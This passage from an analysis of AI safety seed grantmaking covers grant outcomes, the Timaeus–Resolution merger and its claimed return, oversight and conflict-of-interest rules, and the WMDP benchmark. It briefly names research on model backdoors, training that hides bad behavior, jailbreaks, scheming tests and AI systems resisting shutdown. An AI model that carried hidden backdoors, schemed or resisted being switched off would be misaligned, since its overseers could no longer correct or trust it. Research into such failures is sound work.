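Regrantors have also done less after paying than Manifund hoped. Its 2025 announcement promised closer relationships, with advice and introductions, but its review of 2023 had found that grantees and regrantors had little contact once the money was sent, and Manifund offered no further support. Some regrantors did keep in touch. Joseph Bloom sent Abramovitch monthly updates, and Aschenbrenner gave Perez's group $200,000 for computing and another $200,000 two months later, after seeing the group's progress. Paying in two parts gave Aschenbrenner a chance to stop, which a regrantor who spends a $50,000 budget all at once does not have.

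## What became of the organizations, 2023 to 2026

Manifund's favorite example of a successful regrant is the $143,200 that started Timaeus. When Jesse Hoogland's team posted its proposal on Manifund in 2023, it had no other money for the project, but it had just run a conference on the underlying mathematics for about 40 people in person and 140 online. It had also applied to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a $20,000 Speculation Grant that year for "SLT Summit organizers", presumably the same people. Hoogland describes Manifund's money as the team's first funding for research, which is consistent with the team having received that grant earlier.

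### From a six-month project to a $160 million merger

Timaeus launched publicly in October 2023, with Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor, and said it could use another $500,000. Most of that came in the autumn, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel and Lightspeed together recommended about $455,000.

The group had less success with its next request, in mid-2024, when it asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 to apply its methods to four safety problems over eight months. It received $80,680, or 12 percent, according to Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. By then it had raised a total of about $800,000 from small funders, enough to operate until the end of the year.

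A much larger funder then took over. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) lists two grants totaling $1,557,000 in January 2025, both on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and Manifund mentions another $2 million from the same funder that year. Timaeus (2025) reported that it had grown from four people to eight and had around $2.5 million for the year ahead. It was also working with UK AISI on two projects.

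In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging with researchers from UK AISI's alignment team to form a new nonprofit under Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist. The nonprofit launched as Sequent and changed its name to Resolution two weeks later. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend's startup had taken the name Sequent a month earlier. Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation* lists seven founders, four from Timaeus and three from UK AISI, and describes plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

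Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, six weeks after their first conversation. It has committed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The committed money includes a small budget for regranting, so Resolution, which started on regrants, will soon make regrants too.

### The 53-fold return

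The calculation in Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a startup and its first donors as investors:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including Manifund's $143,000.
2. Resolution raised $160 million in 2026. Manifund credits 20 percent of this, or $32 million, to Timaeus.
3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. At 53 times its original value, the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has regranted in its whole history.

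Manifund considers 20 percent a conservative share. About half of the founding team came from Timaeus, but Irving may deserve much of the credit for attracting the money. The result depends heavily on this share and on whether the conditional money counts.

| Share credited to Timaeus | Money counted | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $160 million | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
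| 20% | $160 million | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| 20% | $108 million | 36-fold | $5.15 million |
| 5% | $108 million | 9-fold | $1.3 million |

Leaving out the conditional $52 million is enough to undo Manifund's headline claim, because the grant would then be worth slightly less than the whole program has cost. With a 5 percent share, the grant would be worth a quarter of the program's cost. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can say which share is right. The answer depends on how much less Resolution would have received without Timaeus. That could be close to zero if Coefficient Giving was mainly backing Irving, or most of the money if Irving would not have left the government without partners who had their own theory.

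The calculation also seems to leave out dilution. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same amount of imaginary equity every year, but each sale of new shares reduces the portion that earlier investors own. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself each year, the sales of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have left the 2023 donors with 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, of their original stake. If Manifund's other assumptions held, the 53-fold return would fall to about 27-fold and the $7.6 million to $3.9 million.

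A more basic problem is that the amount an organization raises doesn't measure what its research has achieved. Startup investors bid against one another and lose their own money if they pay too much, so a company's price is some evidence of what it will earn. Resolution has one funder, which will get no money back however good the research is. The $160 million reflects that funder's hopes and the cost of the attempt. Resolution describes its research as a set of bets "all of which could fail". Even the conditional part of the grant depends on hiring and computing, not on research findings.

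Grants were also growing across the field. Coefficient Giving expected to commit about six times as much to technical AI safety and related work in 2026 as it had in 2024. A group that had survived to 2026 without improving could therefore have expected larger offers.

### What the first grant changed

Manifund's more modest claim, that the regrant let Timaeus start months earlier, is much easier to believe. Richardson thinks the group would probably have received its later funding anyway. The pending applications support that view, since the fund that paid $426,000 in the autumn already had the team's request in the summer. Hoogland believes that public backing helped with that request. This is also plausible, but Hoogland was grateful for the regrant and did not see the panel's discussions.

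Manifund argues that starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable, citing *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company has a three-month lead when it fully automates its own research. But three months gained in 2023 help then only if the project keeps that head start. A young team that hires and learns sooner may well keep some of it. By 2026, though, the pace of projects also depended on when UK AISI's researchers were ready to leave and when Coefficient Giving was ready to provide funding.

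### What Timaeus found

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce its errors. Timaeus works with singular learning theory, a mathematical subject founded by Sumio Watanabe, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of this process. Timaeus's main tool is an estimate of the "local learning coefficient", which indicates how much the weights must change to alter the network's behavior and is used as a measure of the network's complexity.

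The 2023 project was meant to find out whether structure inside a network forms in phase transitions, sudden reorganizations during training. At the launch, the team said the strongest criticism it knew of was that such transitions exist but might be too rare to be a good target for alignment work. In its first progress report, Timaeus (2024) also questioned whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities in large enough models, and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic ones.

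The answers were mostly encouraging. Small models do go through sharp transitions, and larger ones also develop in stages, though less abruptly. The coefficient can reveal a new stage even when the model's error rate barely changes. In one experiment, small models first learned a general method for solving a simple statistics problem and later replaced it with one that memorized their training tasks. The theory explains the switch as a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity. By early 2025 the team could estimate the coefficient in models with billions of parameters. A paper on how parts of a model specialize won a spotlight at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

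Richardson wrote in 2025 that the agenda's key insight about phase transitions seemed to have been validated. That is a little generous, given what the team had reported about larger models. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, was more reserved in 2024. Gleave praised the team's speed and its influence on other researchers, but had not studied the theory closely and had previously seen elegant approximations of neural networks explain little. Gleave expected the team to notice if it reached a dead end and to move to something else.

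None of this yet makes AI systems safer. Timaeus acknowledged in 2025 that it had not shown that its methods would work on the largest models or that the understanding would improve safety. Hoogland's final report on the second Manifund grant, in August 2026, is candid about the four safety projects:

- The team worked on telling models that understand a test from those that have memorized it, but never published the main project. Other researchers had developed some of the same ideas.
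- It did not build a detector for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off. Someone else completed a similar project successfully, using a closely related method.
- Work on why training might hide bad behavior instead of removing it led to a position paper and later a conference paper.
- It never started a planned study of attacks that overcome a model's safety training with a very long series of examples.

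One project never began and another was never published, which a donor who looked only at the fundraising would not know. The group received an eighth of its budget, so it could hardly have finished everything, and some of these ideas were clearly valuable to others.

### Other early grants

In its appeal for 2026, Manifund presents six other recipients alongside Timaeus.

| Recipient | Regrant | What it paid for | Was it first? |
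|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | Early development, when it was still a game | Yes |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | Six months of research | No |
| Rob Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Five weeks of research | It came a year before Eleos AI |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | Reporting on AI in China | Yes |
| WMDP | $190,000, January 2024 | Experts to write test questions | Unclear |
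| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | Early growth | No, about $2 million came before |

Neuronpedia and Bloom applied separately but later worked together. Neuronpedia dropped the game and became free software that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study models' internals. Bloom released SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, and worked with Google DeepMind on the related Gemma Scope project. Bloom now leads UK AISI's work on model transparency.

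Bloom had already spent six months as an independent researcher and received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund before Manifund funded him. Lightspeed probably gave him another $52,000, which would bring the total from the three small funders to about $127,000. Each can truthfully list Bloom as a success, so a donor comparing them could easily count him three times.

Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, is a better example of a tiny grant at a turning point. Joel Becker, the regrantor, writes in Manifund's *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood* that he had been encouraging Long to do this research since earlier in 2023. He found it "preposterous" that an expert like Long was unsure whether even to ask an AI company for a desk and access to its models. The regrant helped Long finish a paper with Ethan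 Perez on whether a model's statements about itself could be evidence of its moral status. Long founded Eleos a year later. It has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Manifund describes as the first officially commissioned evaluations of this kind.

Long called the grant "absolutely clutch" in a final report that he admitted was very late. He had a doctorate from New York University and good contacts at AI companies, so he might have finished the paper without it. Still, Becker paid for five specific weeks, so the grant's immediate effect is unusually clear.

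Before the regrants, ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, had a budget of $35,000 a year and no outside funders. The regrants let its founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting. It now has five full-time staff and money from several funders, including Coefficient Giving. Dan Hendrycks wanted Manifund to judge him by WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge. A PhD student and an undergraduate led the project, and its 3,600 questions became the standard test for methods that try to make a model forget hazardous information.

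Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with eight people and now has about forty. It built the first tests for scheming and has examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Many funders contributed to this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 table alone lists $882,500 from Jaan Tallinn through three channels. Manifund generally finds grants less useful once an organization has raised more than $1 million, because large funders should already have noticed it. For the same reason, it was less excited by Evan Hubinger's grant to MATS than by his grants to people he had mentored there.

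Measuring the grants by follow-on funding would reverse this judgment. Manifund guesses that Apollo raised around $20 million in 2026 for its new public benefit company, about a tenfold return. That would make the $335,000 worth about $3.4 million, more than twice the cautious value of the Timaeus grant. A late grant to a group that hardly needed it can therefore score well on this measure, while the makers of a free tool may do very useful work and raise little. In August 2025, Manifund recorded a $7,000 regrant for SAE Lens and related projects, and $18,000 of bridge funding that summer for TransformerLens, another library for studying models.

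### Grants that disappointed and projects that ended

Failures are much harder to find out about. None of the three regrants that Richardson's 2025 review called poor fits had failed. Austin Chen added a note to the review saying he thought some recipients were excellent but could have found money elsewhere. He compared these grants to late investments in companies whose value everyone already knows.

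Even projects that the review rated highly had disappointments. Arb Research published its 2024 survey of AI safety work as planned, but the survey received about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous year's. A more expensive version would have included a polished report for policymakers, but Open Philanthropy declined to fund that part, so Arb didn't produce it and put the spare money toward the next edition. Richardson would still have supported the grant knowing all this.

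Some organizations, including Apart Research, nearly closed but survived. Manifund's regrantors funded most of Apart's emergency appeal in 2025. Gavin Leech, one of those regrantors, compared Apart with four similar programs that bring people into AI safety and noted that three of the four also struggled to attract institutional funders. A seed grant can therefore lead to several years of useful work without creating a stable organization.

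Other projects end because their people take jobs, as Bloom did with the British government and some of the Long-Term Future Fund's researchers probably did at Anthropic. All of these projects would look like failures in a count of surviving organizations or later grants. A funder that wanted more independent groups might reasonably be disappointed, but one that wanted more skilled people working on alignment would be pleased, provided the employer would not have hired them anyway. Timaeus would also appear as closed in a count of survivors, because it no longer exists as a separate organization.

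Successful organizations can add to these departures. Resolution is recruiting experienced researchers at salaries well above usual nonprofit rates, and it does not currently plan to train people who need a lot of mentoring. It has acknowledged that it may hire people who would otherwise have founded new groups, and that this could leave fewer opportunities for beginners. The success of one seed grant may therefore leave fewer good applicants for some later ones.

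### The 2021 review

The forecaster Nuño Sempere came closer to a full count in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). It covered every grant from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds except five, worth $195,000, which Sempere left out because of perceived conflicts of interest. By then, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and judged the results on his own, mostly without contacting anyone. He aimed to get most of the value of a thorough evaluation with a fraction of the work.

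| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40 percent and found it a little disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The table supports a somewhat higher figure, since 11 of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected. Those grants received 41 percent of the money. If every grantee in the last category, where information is missing, had also succeeded, the figures would be 74 percent of the grants and 76 percent of the money. Grants in that category were larger, averaging $48,000 against $30,000 for the rest.

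Finding nothing online about a grantee was poor evidence that it had failed. Sempere at first assumed that grantees with no online trace had achieved nothing, but following up on some of them revealed work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere's ratings can also reflect quite different kinds of success. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected because the nine videos made after it averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before. It was still uncertain whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. A $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow kept it open until 2020, when it began to support itself. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, but noted that the case for the center's impact was about the same as three years earlier.

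These ratings mostly show whether people did what they had proposed. If they measured impact, six clear failures among 23 grants would be surprisingly few for a fund whose bets usually fail. Hits-based giving relies on a few very large successes, and two years is seldom long enough to recognize one.

Grantees who had already done similar work did noticeably better. Sempere suggested paying people after they have pursued an idea for free and shown they can do it. This would probably raise the success rate, but it would exclude the people a seed grant helps most, those who can't afford to work unpaid.

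Sempere shared the individual evaluations with some of the fund's managers, who found them at least somewhat useful. Sempere did not publish them, because a public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk and might also be wrong. That humane reasoning helps explain why successes are so much easier to read about. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a similar review.

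### How many seed grantees went on to win more

Later success looks almost routine among the new groups with well-known histories. Timaeus, Neuronpedia, Eleos and ChinaTalk all attracted other funders. Palisade Research got $98,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for the second half of that year lists another $565,627 for it (including Lightspeed's share), nearly six times as much.

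But people remember these groups because they did well. Manifund chose the examples in its appeal itself, partly by asking the AI model Claude to rank its past regrants and using six of the top eight. The seven recipients, counting Bloom and Neuronpedia separately, received about $741,000, or roughly 15 percent of everything Manifund has regranted. The dashboard lists 201 projects, so a donor reading the appeal learns little about what became of the other 194. Nor can the donor tell from these stories whether an expert regrantor might have expected one project as successful as Timaeus among 200, or five.

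Lightspeed's 2023 awards allow a rough count that isn't limited to known successes. Sixty-six of its 95 recipients got less than $100,000, although some, such as 80,000 Hours, were already well established. At least two new groups among the 66, Timaeus and Catalyze Impact, later received larger sums. Catalyze Impact got $30,000 in 2023 and $74,000 in 2025. Two others among the 66 seem to have joined existing organizations. Bloom went to UK AISI, and Liam Carroll, probably the person behind "Carroll Developmental Interpretability", went to work with Timaeus and an Australian institute.

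Two out of 66 is 3 percent, which is a minimum, and the true share is almost certainly much higher. The table describes so few of these awards that tracing the rest would require identifying each person and checking every later funder's records, including grants that recipients asked to keep private. Counting the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees would be just as difficult, because its reports omit some grants and list others anonymously.

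A useful count would start with every seed grant from a given year, listed before the outcomes were known. It would show whether each recipient had produced the promised work, raised more money, taken a related job or left the field. It would also need a comparison group, because talented people might have done well without the grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund had the data to compare similar applicants who did and did not get grants, because its managers scored applications and raised the bar for funding from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022. An applicant who scored 2.2 would normally have been funded in October but not in December. If the two groups later did equally well, the grants probably made little difference to people near the bar. The comparison would still be imperfect, because FTX also collapsed in November and left the December group with fewer other funders to apply to.

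## Oversight: who checks a new organization after the money is paid

Comparing funded and rejected applicants could show whether a fund's choices mattered, but only years later. While a project is running, a funder has other ways to detect problems and sometimes stop them.

### What a funder can do after deciding

A funder has six main ways to keep some control over a grant:

- pay in installments and stop if the work goes badly
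- require reports on the work or the spending
- pay a fiscal sponsor, which can refuse an improper expense
- take a seat on the organization's board
- refuse to fund it again
- criticize it in public

A funder and grantee must agree on installments, reports, sponsors and board seats before the money goes out, which takes time that a fast funder is trying to save. Fast funders therefore tend to rely on refusing another grant or criticizing the last one, since neither needs preparation.

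The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes held money back. Its *May 2021* (2021) lists $26,500 for Josh Jacobson, who was studying practical ways to improve productivity and protect life, and earmarks another $26,500 for possible later use. The fund also received progress reports. In one, summarized by the Long-Term Future Fund (2024), a student had published several papers, won places in four of six PhD programs, and finished early enough not to need the whole grant.

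EA Funds' grant agreements often let it take money back if progress was unsatisfactory. One of its grantmakers was nervous about doing this unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress beforehand, but was more comfortable doing it when a grantee had spent the money on something other than the grant's purpose. Grantees often asked, without prompting, to change their plans, or to return money when they felt they had done too little.

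The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes some of its grants, such as those to companies, through an affiliated company, Survival and Flourishing .Com (SFC). SFC's standard terms require grantees to get written permission before spending the money on anything outside a stated purpose, and to send whatever reports the agreement specifies. For other Speculation Grants, the main check is the panel's later review, which can add money but does not take any back.

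At Manifund, regrantors have most of the control. Donors cannot veto grants made from the budgets they fund, because Manifund thinks the extra coordination would be burdensome and would barely improve the grants. A donor who dislikes a regrantor's choices can only stop giving.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Speculation Grants | Lightspeed Grants | Manifund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installments | Sometimes | Panel may add money later | Unclear | Up to the regrantor |
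| Reports | Progress reports | Written into SFC's agreements | Unclear | Public final reports, some very late |
| Fiscal sponsor | Optional | Individuals need one | Hack Club Bank for those without one | Manifund pays individuals itself |
| Next grant | Same team decides | A new panel decides | No second round | Any regrantor can decide |
| Public reasons | Detailed at first, later mostly brief | Amounts without reasons | Mostly amounts only | Each regrantor's reasons |
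| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure or withdrawal | Speculators cannot value their own grants | Unclear | Disclosure and a closer look |

None of the four usually required a board seat. Lightspeed's entries are unclear because Lightcone published so little about the round. Lightcone never held another round, so it had no chance to withhold further funding from a disappointing grantee.

### Why so few checks happen

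Suppose a manager spends ten hours checking each grant after paying it, through two calls, a written report and a look at the accounts. The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, so these checks would have taken 2,630 hours. Nine managers working 3 to 10 hours a week have between 1,350 and 4,500 hours a year for all their work. Even if each worked 10 hours a week, the checks would have taken more than half of their time, and applicants were already waiting too long for replies.

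At $100 an hour, these checks would add $1,000 to the cost of each grant. That is a small part of a $1 million grant, so large funders can afford to monitor their grantees much more closely, although those grantees usually already have accountants and experienced directors.

Funders may also rely on one another for oversight. Three small funders supported Joseph Bloom, for example, and each could reasonably have assumed that another was following the work, though one regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, did get monthly updates. To use invented numbers, suppose a funder acting alone has a 30 percent chance of noticing a serious problem. If four such funders check independently, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one notices. If each relaxes because the others are involved, and its own chance drops to 5 percent, the combined chance is only 19 percent. An organization with four respected funders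 can thus end up with less supervision than an organization with one.

A researcher working alone has no board. One funded through Manifund also doesn't need to find a fiscal sponsor, so no outside sponsor approves each expense.

A new nonprofit has a board that can reject the budget and dismiss the executive director. But the founder usually recruits the first board members, often from friends and colleagues who already believe in the project, and they rely on the founder for most of their information about it. A funder could insist on an independent board member or take a seat itself. A seat would give the grantmaker better information, but also a personal stake in the organization, which makes it harder to judge the next application fairly. Some people in the field consider a seat a normal form of control for a large donor, while others think the grantmaker should always disclose it and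 often stay out of later funding decisions.

Outsiders find it difficult to check what a grant achieved. *Review of past grants* describes one person's attempt to do so using EA Funds' public database. In July 2022, Lone Pine Games got $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of designing an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. This doesn't show that the company did anything wrong, and Nuño Sempere's review had already found that some grantees with no online trace had done real work. But a donor could not tell from the public record whether a project had honestly failed or had never been seriously attempted.

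Payout reports are also a weak way to find misconduct. The Long-Term Future Fund showed its reports to grantees before publishing them. This was considerate and probably prevented errors, but it gave the fund another reason to be gentle, and an employee with a complaint about the founder had no such chance to comment.

### Rules for grants to friends

Grantmakers in a small field often know the applicants well. In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund asked for public comments on a draft conflict-of-interest policy, *Request for Feedback*. The draft distinguished conflicts that a fund manager only had to disclose from those that required recusal, which barred the manager from voting. Its main rules were roughly as follows.

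| Relationship with the applicant | Disclose it? | Vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Current partner, partner within the past year, or close family | To the other managers | No |
| Housemate, or a serious relationship that ended earlier | Publicly | Yes |
| Close friend, seen for about four hours a month | Yes | Yes |
| Collaborator on a project involving $10,000 or 50 hours of work | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary friend | Not required | Yes |

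The manager who drafted the conflict-of-interest policy argued that recusal would hurt decisions because usually only one or two people at the fund knew enough to judge a project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The team could not spend more than about an hour together on any one grant, so if the expert withdrew, the others would have to take the expert's word or turn down a grant that might be excellent. Taking the expert's word would hide the conflict, because the others' votes would mainly reflect their trust in the expert. The drafter also argued that a strict rule would discourage managers from getting to know promising researchers, and preferred to collect more outside references and give less weight to the conflicted manager's vote.

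Several commenters found this too lax. One thought that close friends and active collaborators should always recuse themselves, and that even ordinary friends should disclose the relationship. Others suggested that the remaining managers investigate the application, with the conflicted manager supplying information but not helping decide. That would be a better safeguard. The fund's strongest argument against it was lack of time, since it is hard for a fund to be both expert and impartial when it has only an hour for discussion.

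A later internal version was stricter about voting. By default, managers with a conflict, which could include a close friendship or shared home, had to stay out of the discussion and the vote. However, the fund no longer had to disclose conflicts in its public reports. This protected people's privacy, but donors could not see how often managers followed the rule.

The other funds have less detailed rules. The Survival and Flourishing Fund bars Speculators from valuing their own grants, but its published terms include no conflict-of-interest rule for the original grant decision. Manifund asks regrantors to state any conflicts on the grant page, next to their reasons for the grant. It also gave two of its own staff, Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg, budgets of $50,000 each, mainly so they could test the website as users. Manifund's board of advisors approved this, but it meant that the people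 who reviewed other regrantors' choices were also making grants themselves.

Manifund says many of its 2025 regrantors began as its grantees, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Former grantees understand what a new group needs, and Manifund had already seen their work. But a grantee who hopes to become a regrantor has a reason not to criticize Manifund or its regrantors harshly.

### Dan Hendrycks and the WMDP benchmark

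A short disclosure can leave out a lot, as one of Manifund's most successful grants shows. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, used his regranting budget to support WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge in AI models. Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs* records that he wanted to give $280,000. Rachel Weinberg approved only $190,000, all that was left in the regrantors' pot, and apologized to the researchers for raising their hopes.

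The proposal named Alexander Pan, a PhD student at Berkeley, and Nathaniel Li, an undergraduate there, as research leads. Under conflicts of interest, Hendrycks wrote, "I will be helping advise this project." The proposal contains a similar first-person sentence but describes both students in the third person, so Hendrycks seems to have written at least part of the request he approved.

The published paper suggests a larger role. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lists Hendrycks as last author and as one of two people who shared the senior advising role. About 15 of the 54 authors, including Li, gave the Center for AI Safety as an affiliation, and the contact address was the center's. The center announced in its *AI Safety Newsletter #32* that it had partnered with Scale AI, a data company, to create the test. The grant page does not mention the center, so a donor could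 learn that Hendrycks was advising two students but not that his organization was one of the project's main partners. The partnership may have grown after the grant, although the paper came out only about two months later.

The money was for outside consultants and contractors to help build the dataset, and there is no sign that Hendrycks or the center kept any of it. Li and colleagues put the total cost at over $200,000, so the regrant could have covered most of it. Hendrycks and the center did benefit from the credit for a test that became standard in its field. When Manifund praised the grant in 2026, it still described WMDP as a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate.

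None of this makes it a bad grant. Hendrycks probably understood the project better than any other regrantor, and regranting is meant to use that kind of knowledge. He also named a real risk, that the project had many parts and a short deadline. But he was advising the team, and he was the only person who publicly assessed the science and the budget. Weinberg's stated reason for approving the grant was that such research was clearly within Manifund's scope.

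Hendrycks's later regrant of $250,000 involved a more direct conflict of interest. Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety* lists him and two other leaders of the Center for AI Safety as team members. The money would pay for writers, an editor, a project manager and marketing. His disclosure was again a single sentence, saying he would advise the project. He later became the publication's editor-in-chief.

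Richardson considered this a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, since a donor who wanted to support the center could give to it directly. Richardson wanted such grants treated with more skepticism, not banned. Hendrycks replied that WMDP was a fairer example. That addresses doubts about the quality of his choices, but not whether he should have made them alone. The charity behind the Long-Term Future Fund had drafted a general policy barring managers from proposing grants to their employers. Manifund could have kept Hendrycks's expertise and still asked a regrantor uninvolved in either project to approve the payment.

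### Can a small grant do only small harm?

Defenders of fast funding argue that small grants limit the damage. If a $25,000 project goes wrong, the donor loses $25,000, and the researcher finds it harder to get another grant. They also argue that regrantors risk their reputations when they publish their reasons for a grant, and that heavier checks would make regrantors as slow as the foundations they are meant to complement.

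The last point applies mainly to checks before payment. A call three months later takes staff time but doesn't delay anyone's rent money. How well reputation works as a check also depends on the fund. Manifund says it gives more detail about each grant than any other AI safety grantmaker, and this openness lets anyone examine Hendrycks's disclosures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not publicly match Speculators to their grants. Even at Manifund, criticism usually comes after the grant has been paid.

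Limiting the loss to the size of the grant works well for ordinary waste. Suppose one grantee in twenty would waste a $25,000 grant, and checking each grantee for $1,000 would save half the money in half of these cases. The checks would save about $310 per grant on average, so they would not be worth their cost.

Some harms can be much larger than the grant. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one grantee in a hundred would do $500,000 of harm to other people. A $1,000 check that prevented half of these cases would avoid $2,500 of harm per grant and would easily be worth its cost. If it prevented only one in ten, it would avoid $500 and would not be worth its cost, even with the savings on waste. Whether the check is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely it is to catch these large harms.

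WMDP could have done this kind of harm. A careless set of questions about biological, chemical and computer weapons might have helped the people it was meant to stop, and done far more than $190,000 in damage. To prevent this, the researchers wrote questions about knowledge related to the most dangerous information, removed sensitive and export-controlled material, and had at least two experts from different organizations check every question. These safeguards were much better than a part-time funder could have provided, but they depended on the team's own care, and another team with the same grant might have been less careful.

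Mistreatment of staff is harder for a funder to notice. Even a small grant can make a founder someone's employer, with control over their pay, their references and perhaps their future in a small field. A very small group has no personnel department, and its board may consist of the founder's friends. A progress report is unlikely to reveal mistreatment, because the founder writes it. A fiscal sponsor that employs the staff could hear complaints, but an organization paid directly has nobody to do this. Giving employees someone independent to contact would probably be more useful than asking founders for more paperwork.

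### The 2026 debate about a court

Writers in the field returned to these questions in November 2026, when large new sums were becoming available. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worried that "freewheeling regranting much like 2022" had returned. Young asked about mistakes by the Future Fund and the people around it, including which grants had done the most harm, rather than about the FTX fraud.

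No one named a harmful grant in the first replies. Young had heard that some groups of friends had started performing for regrantors, and that at least one regrantor chose people they found attractive. These stories are secondhand and anonymous, and can't be verified from the discussion. But they describe a risk that conflict rules for existing relationships may miss, because a regrantor's budget can change how people treat them before there is anything to disclose. Young suggested stronger conflict reporting, perhaps with prediction markets on whether evaluators would fail to declare something important.

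Austin Chen thought the biggest mistakes of 2022 had been failures to act. He also questioned the Future Fund's decision to keep regrantors' names private. He respected the aim of not distorting relationships in the community but doubted that secrecy had achieved it. Manifund made its regrantors' names public, which lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest but also lets everyone see whom to impress.

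Young also thought the field had too little capacity to investigate its donors, and that Open Philanthropy should have set aside money to investigate Sam Bankman-Fried and its own main donors, however awkward that would have been. Young wanted investigative journalists to apply for funding and asked whether funders would listen to unwelcome findings.

Chen proposed an "AI safety court" for complaints about people. It would hear allegations and publish its verdicts and reasons, as American courts do, but would be much easier to use. People who run events, shared offices and admissions processes could rely on its findings. Chen also suggested mediation or arbitration as a milder alternative. The Centre for Effective Altruism already has a community health team, but Chen didn't think it tried to act as a court, and its work centers on effective altruism. Young thought the team was better than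 a likely replacement, but acknowledged that others strongly disagreed.

A shared body would address the problem of funders each leaving the checking to someone else. It could also hear from employees, whom payout reports leave out. But it would have no legal power, so its verdicts would matter only if funders and employers agreed to act on them. It would need money from people other than those it might judge, which is hard to find when a few donors support most of the field. A public verdict based on weak evidence could also ruin someone. Young worried that a system for reporting problems might discourage people from taking risks, but thought having none was bad too.

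A full investigation could easily cost more than the seed grant that led to it. But a court would spend money on one only after someone complained, while ten-hour checks would cost money for every grantee. A court would therefore be a more practical safeguard for small grants, if employees trusted it enough to come forward.

### Biologists who could afford to fail

The best measured evidence on tolerance of failure comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, with scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Institute supports people for about five years, lets them change topics and gives them detailed feedback. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding while looking for other money. The NIH mostly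 funds specific projects for three to five years, and researchers who cannot show results may lose their grants.

The Hughes group was 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and then relied mainly on ordinary grants. Azoulay and colleagues removed people with no good match, which left 69 Hughes scientists and 348 others. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the Hughes scientists before appointment and then compared how much each group's output changed.

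| Papers published | Estimated effect of Hughes funding |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Among the most-cited 5% in the life sciences | 55% more |
| Among the most-cited 1% | 97% more |
| Cited less than anything the scientist had published before | 35% more |

The Hughes scientists had more great successes and more flops, as expected under hits-based giving, though the figure for flops comes from a simpler comparison between the two groups. They also changed topics more. But the two groups' output was similar for about three years after appointment, and a clear gap appeared only after four or five years. A Speculation Grant panel that gives its opinion within a year would have seen almost no difference.

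The study did not assign funding at random, and the Hughes selectors may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Hughes scientists also had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* calls the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and questions whether the model would work beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues also doubted that the model would be easy to expand, partly because good feedback takes so much of leading scientists' time.

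The study also looks at a later career stage than that of an alignment group receiving its first grant. The prizewinners had already received something like a seed grant, such as $60,000 a year for four years, and the study compared what happened under different funding afterwards. It is therefore better evidence for patient follow-on funding than for quick first grants.

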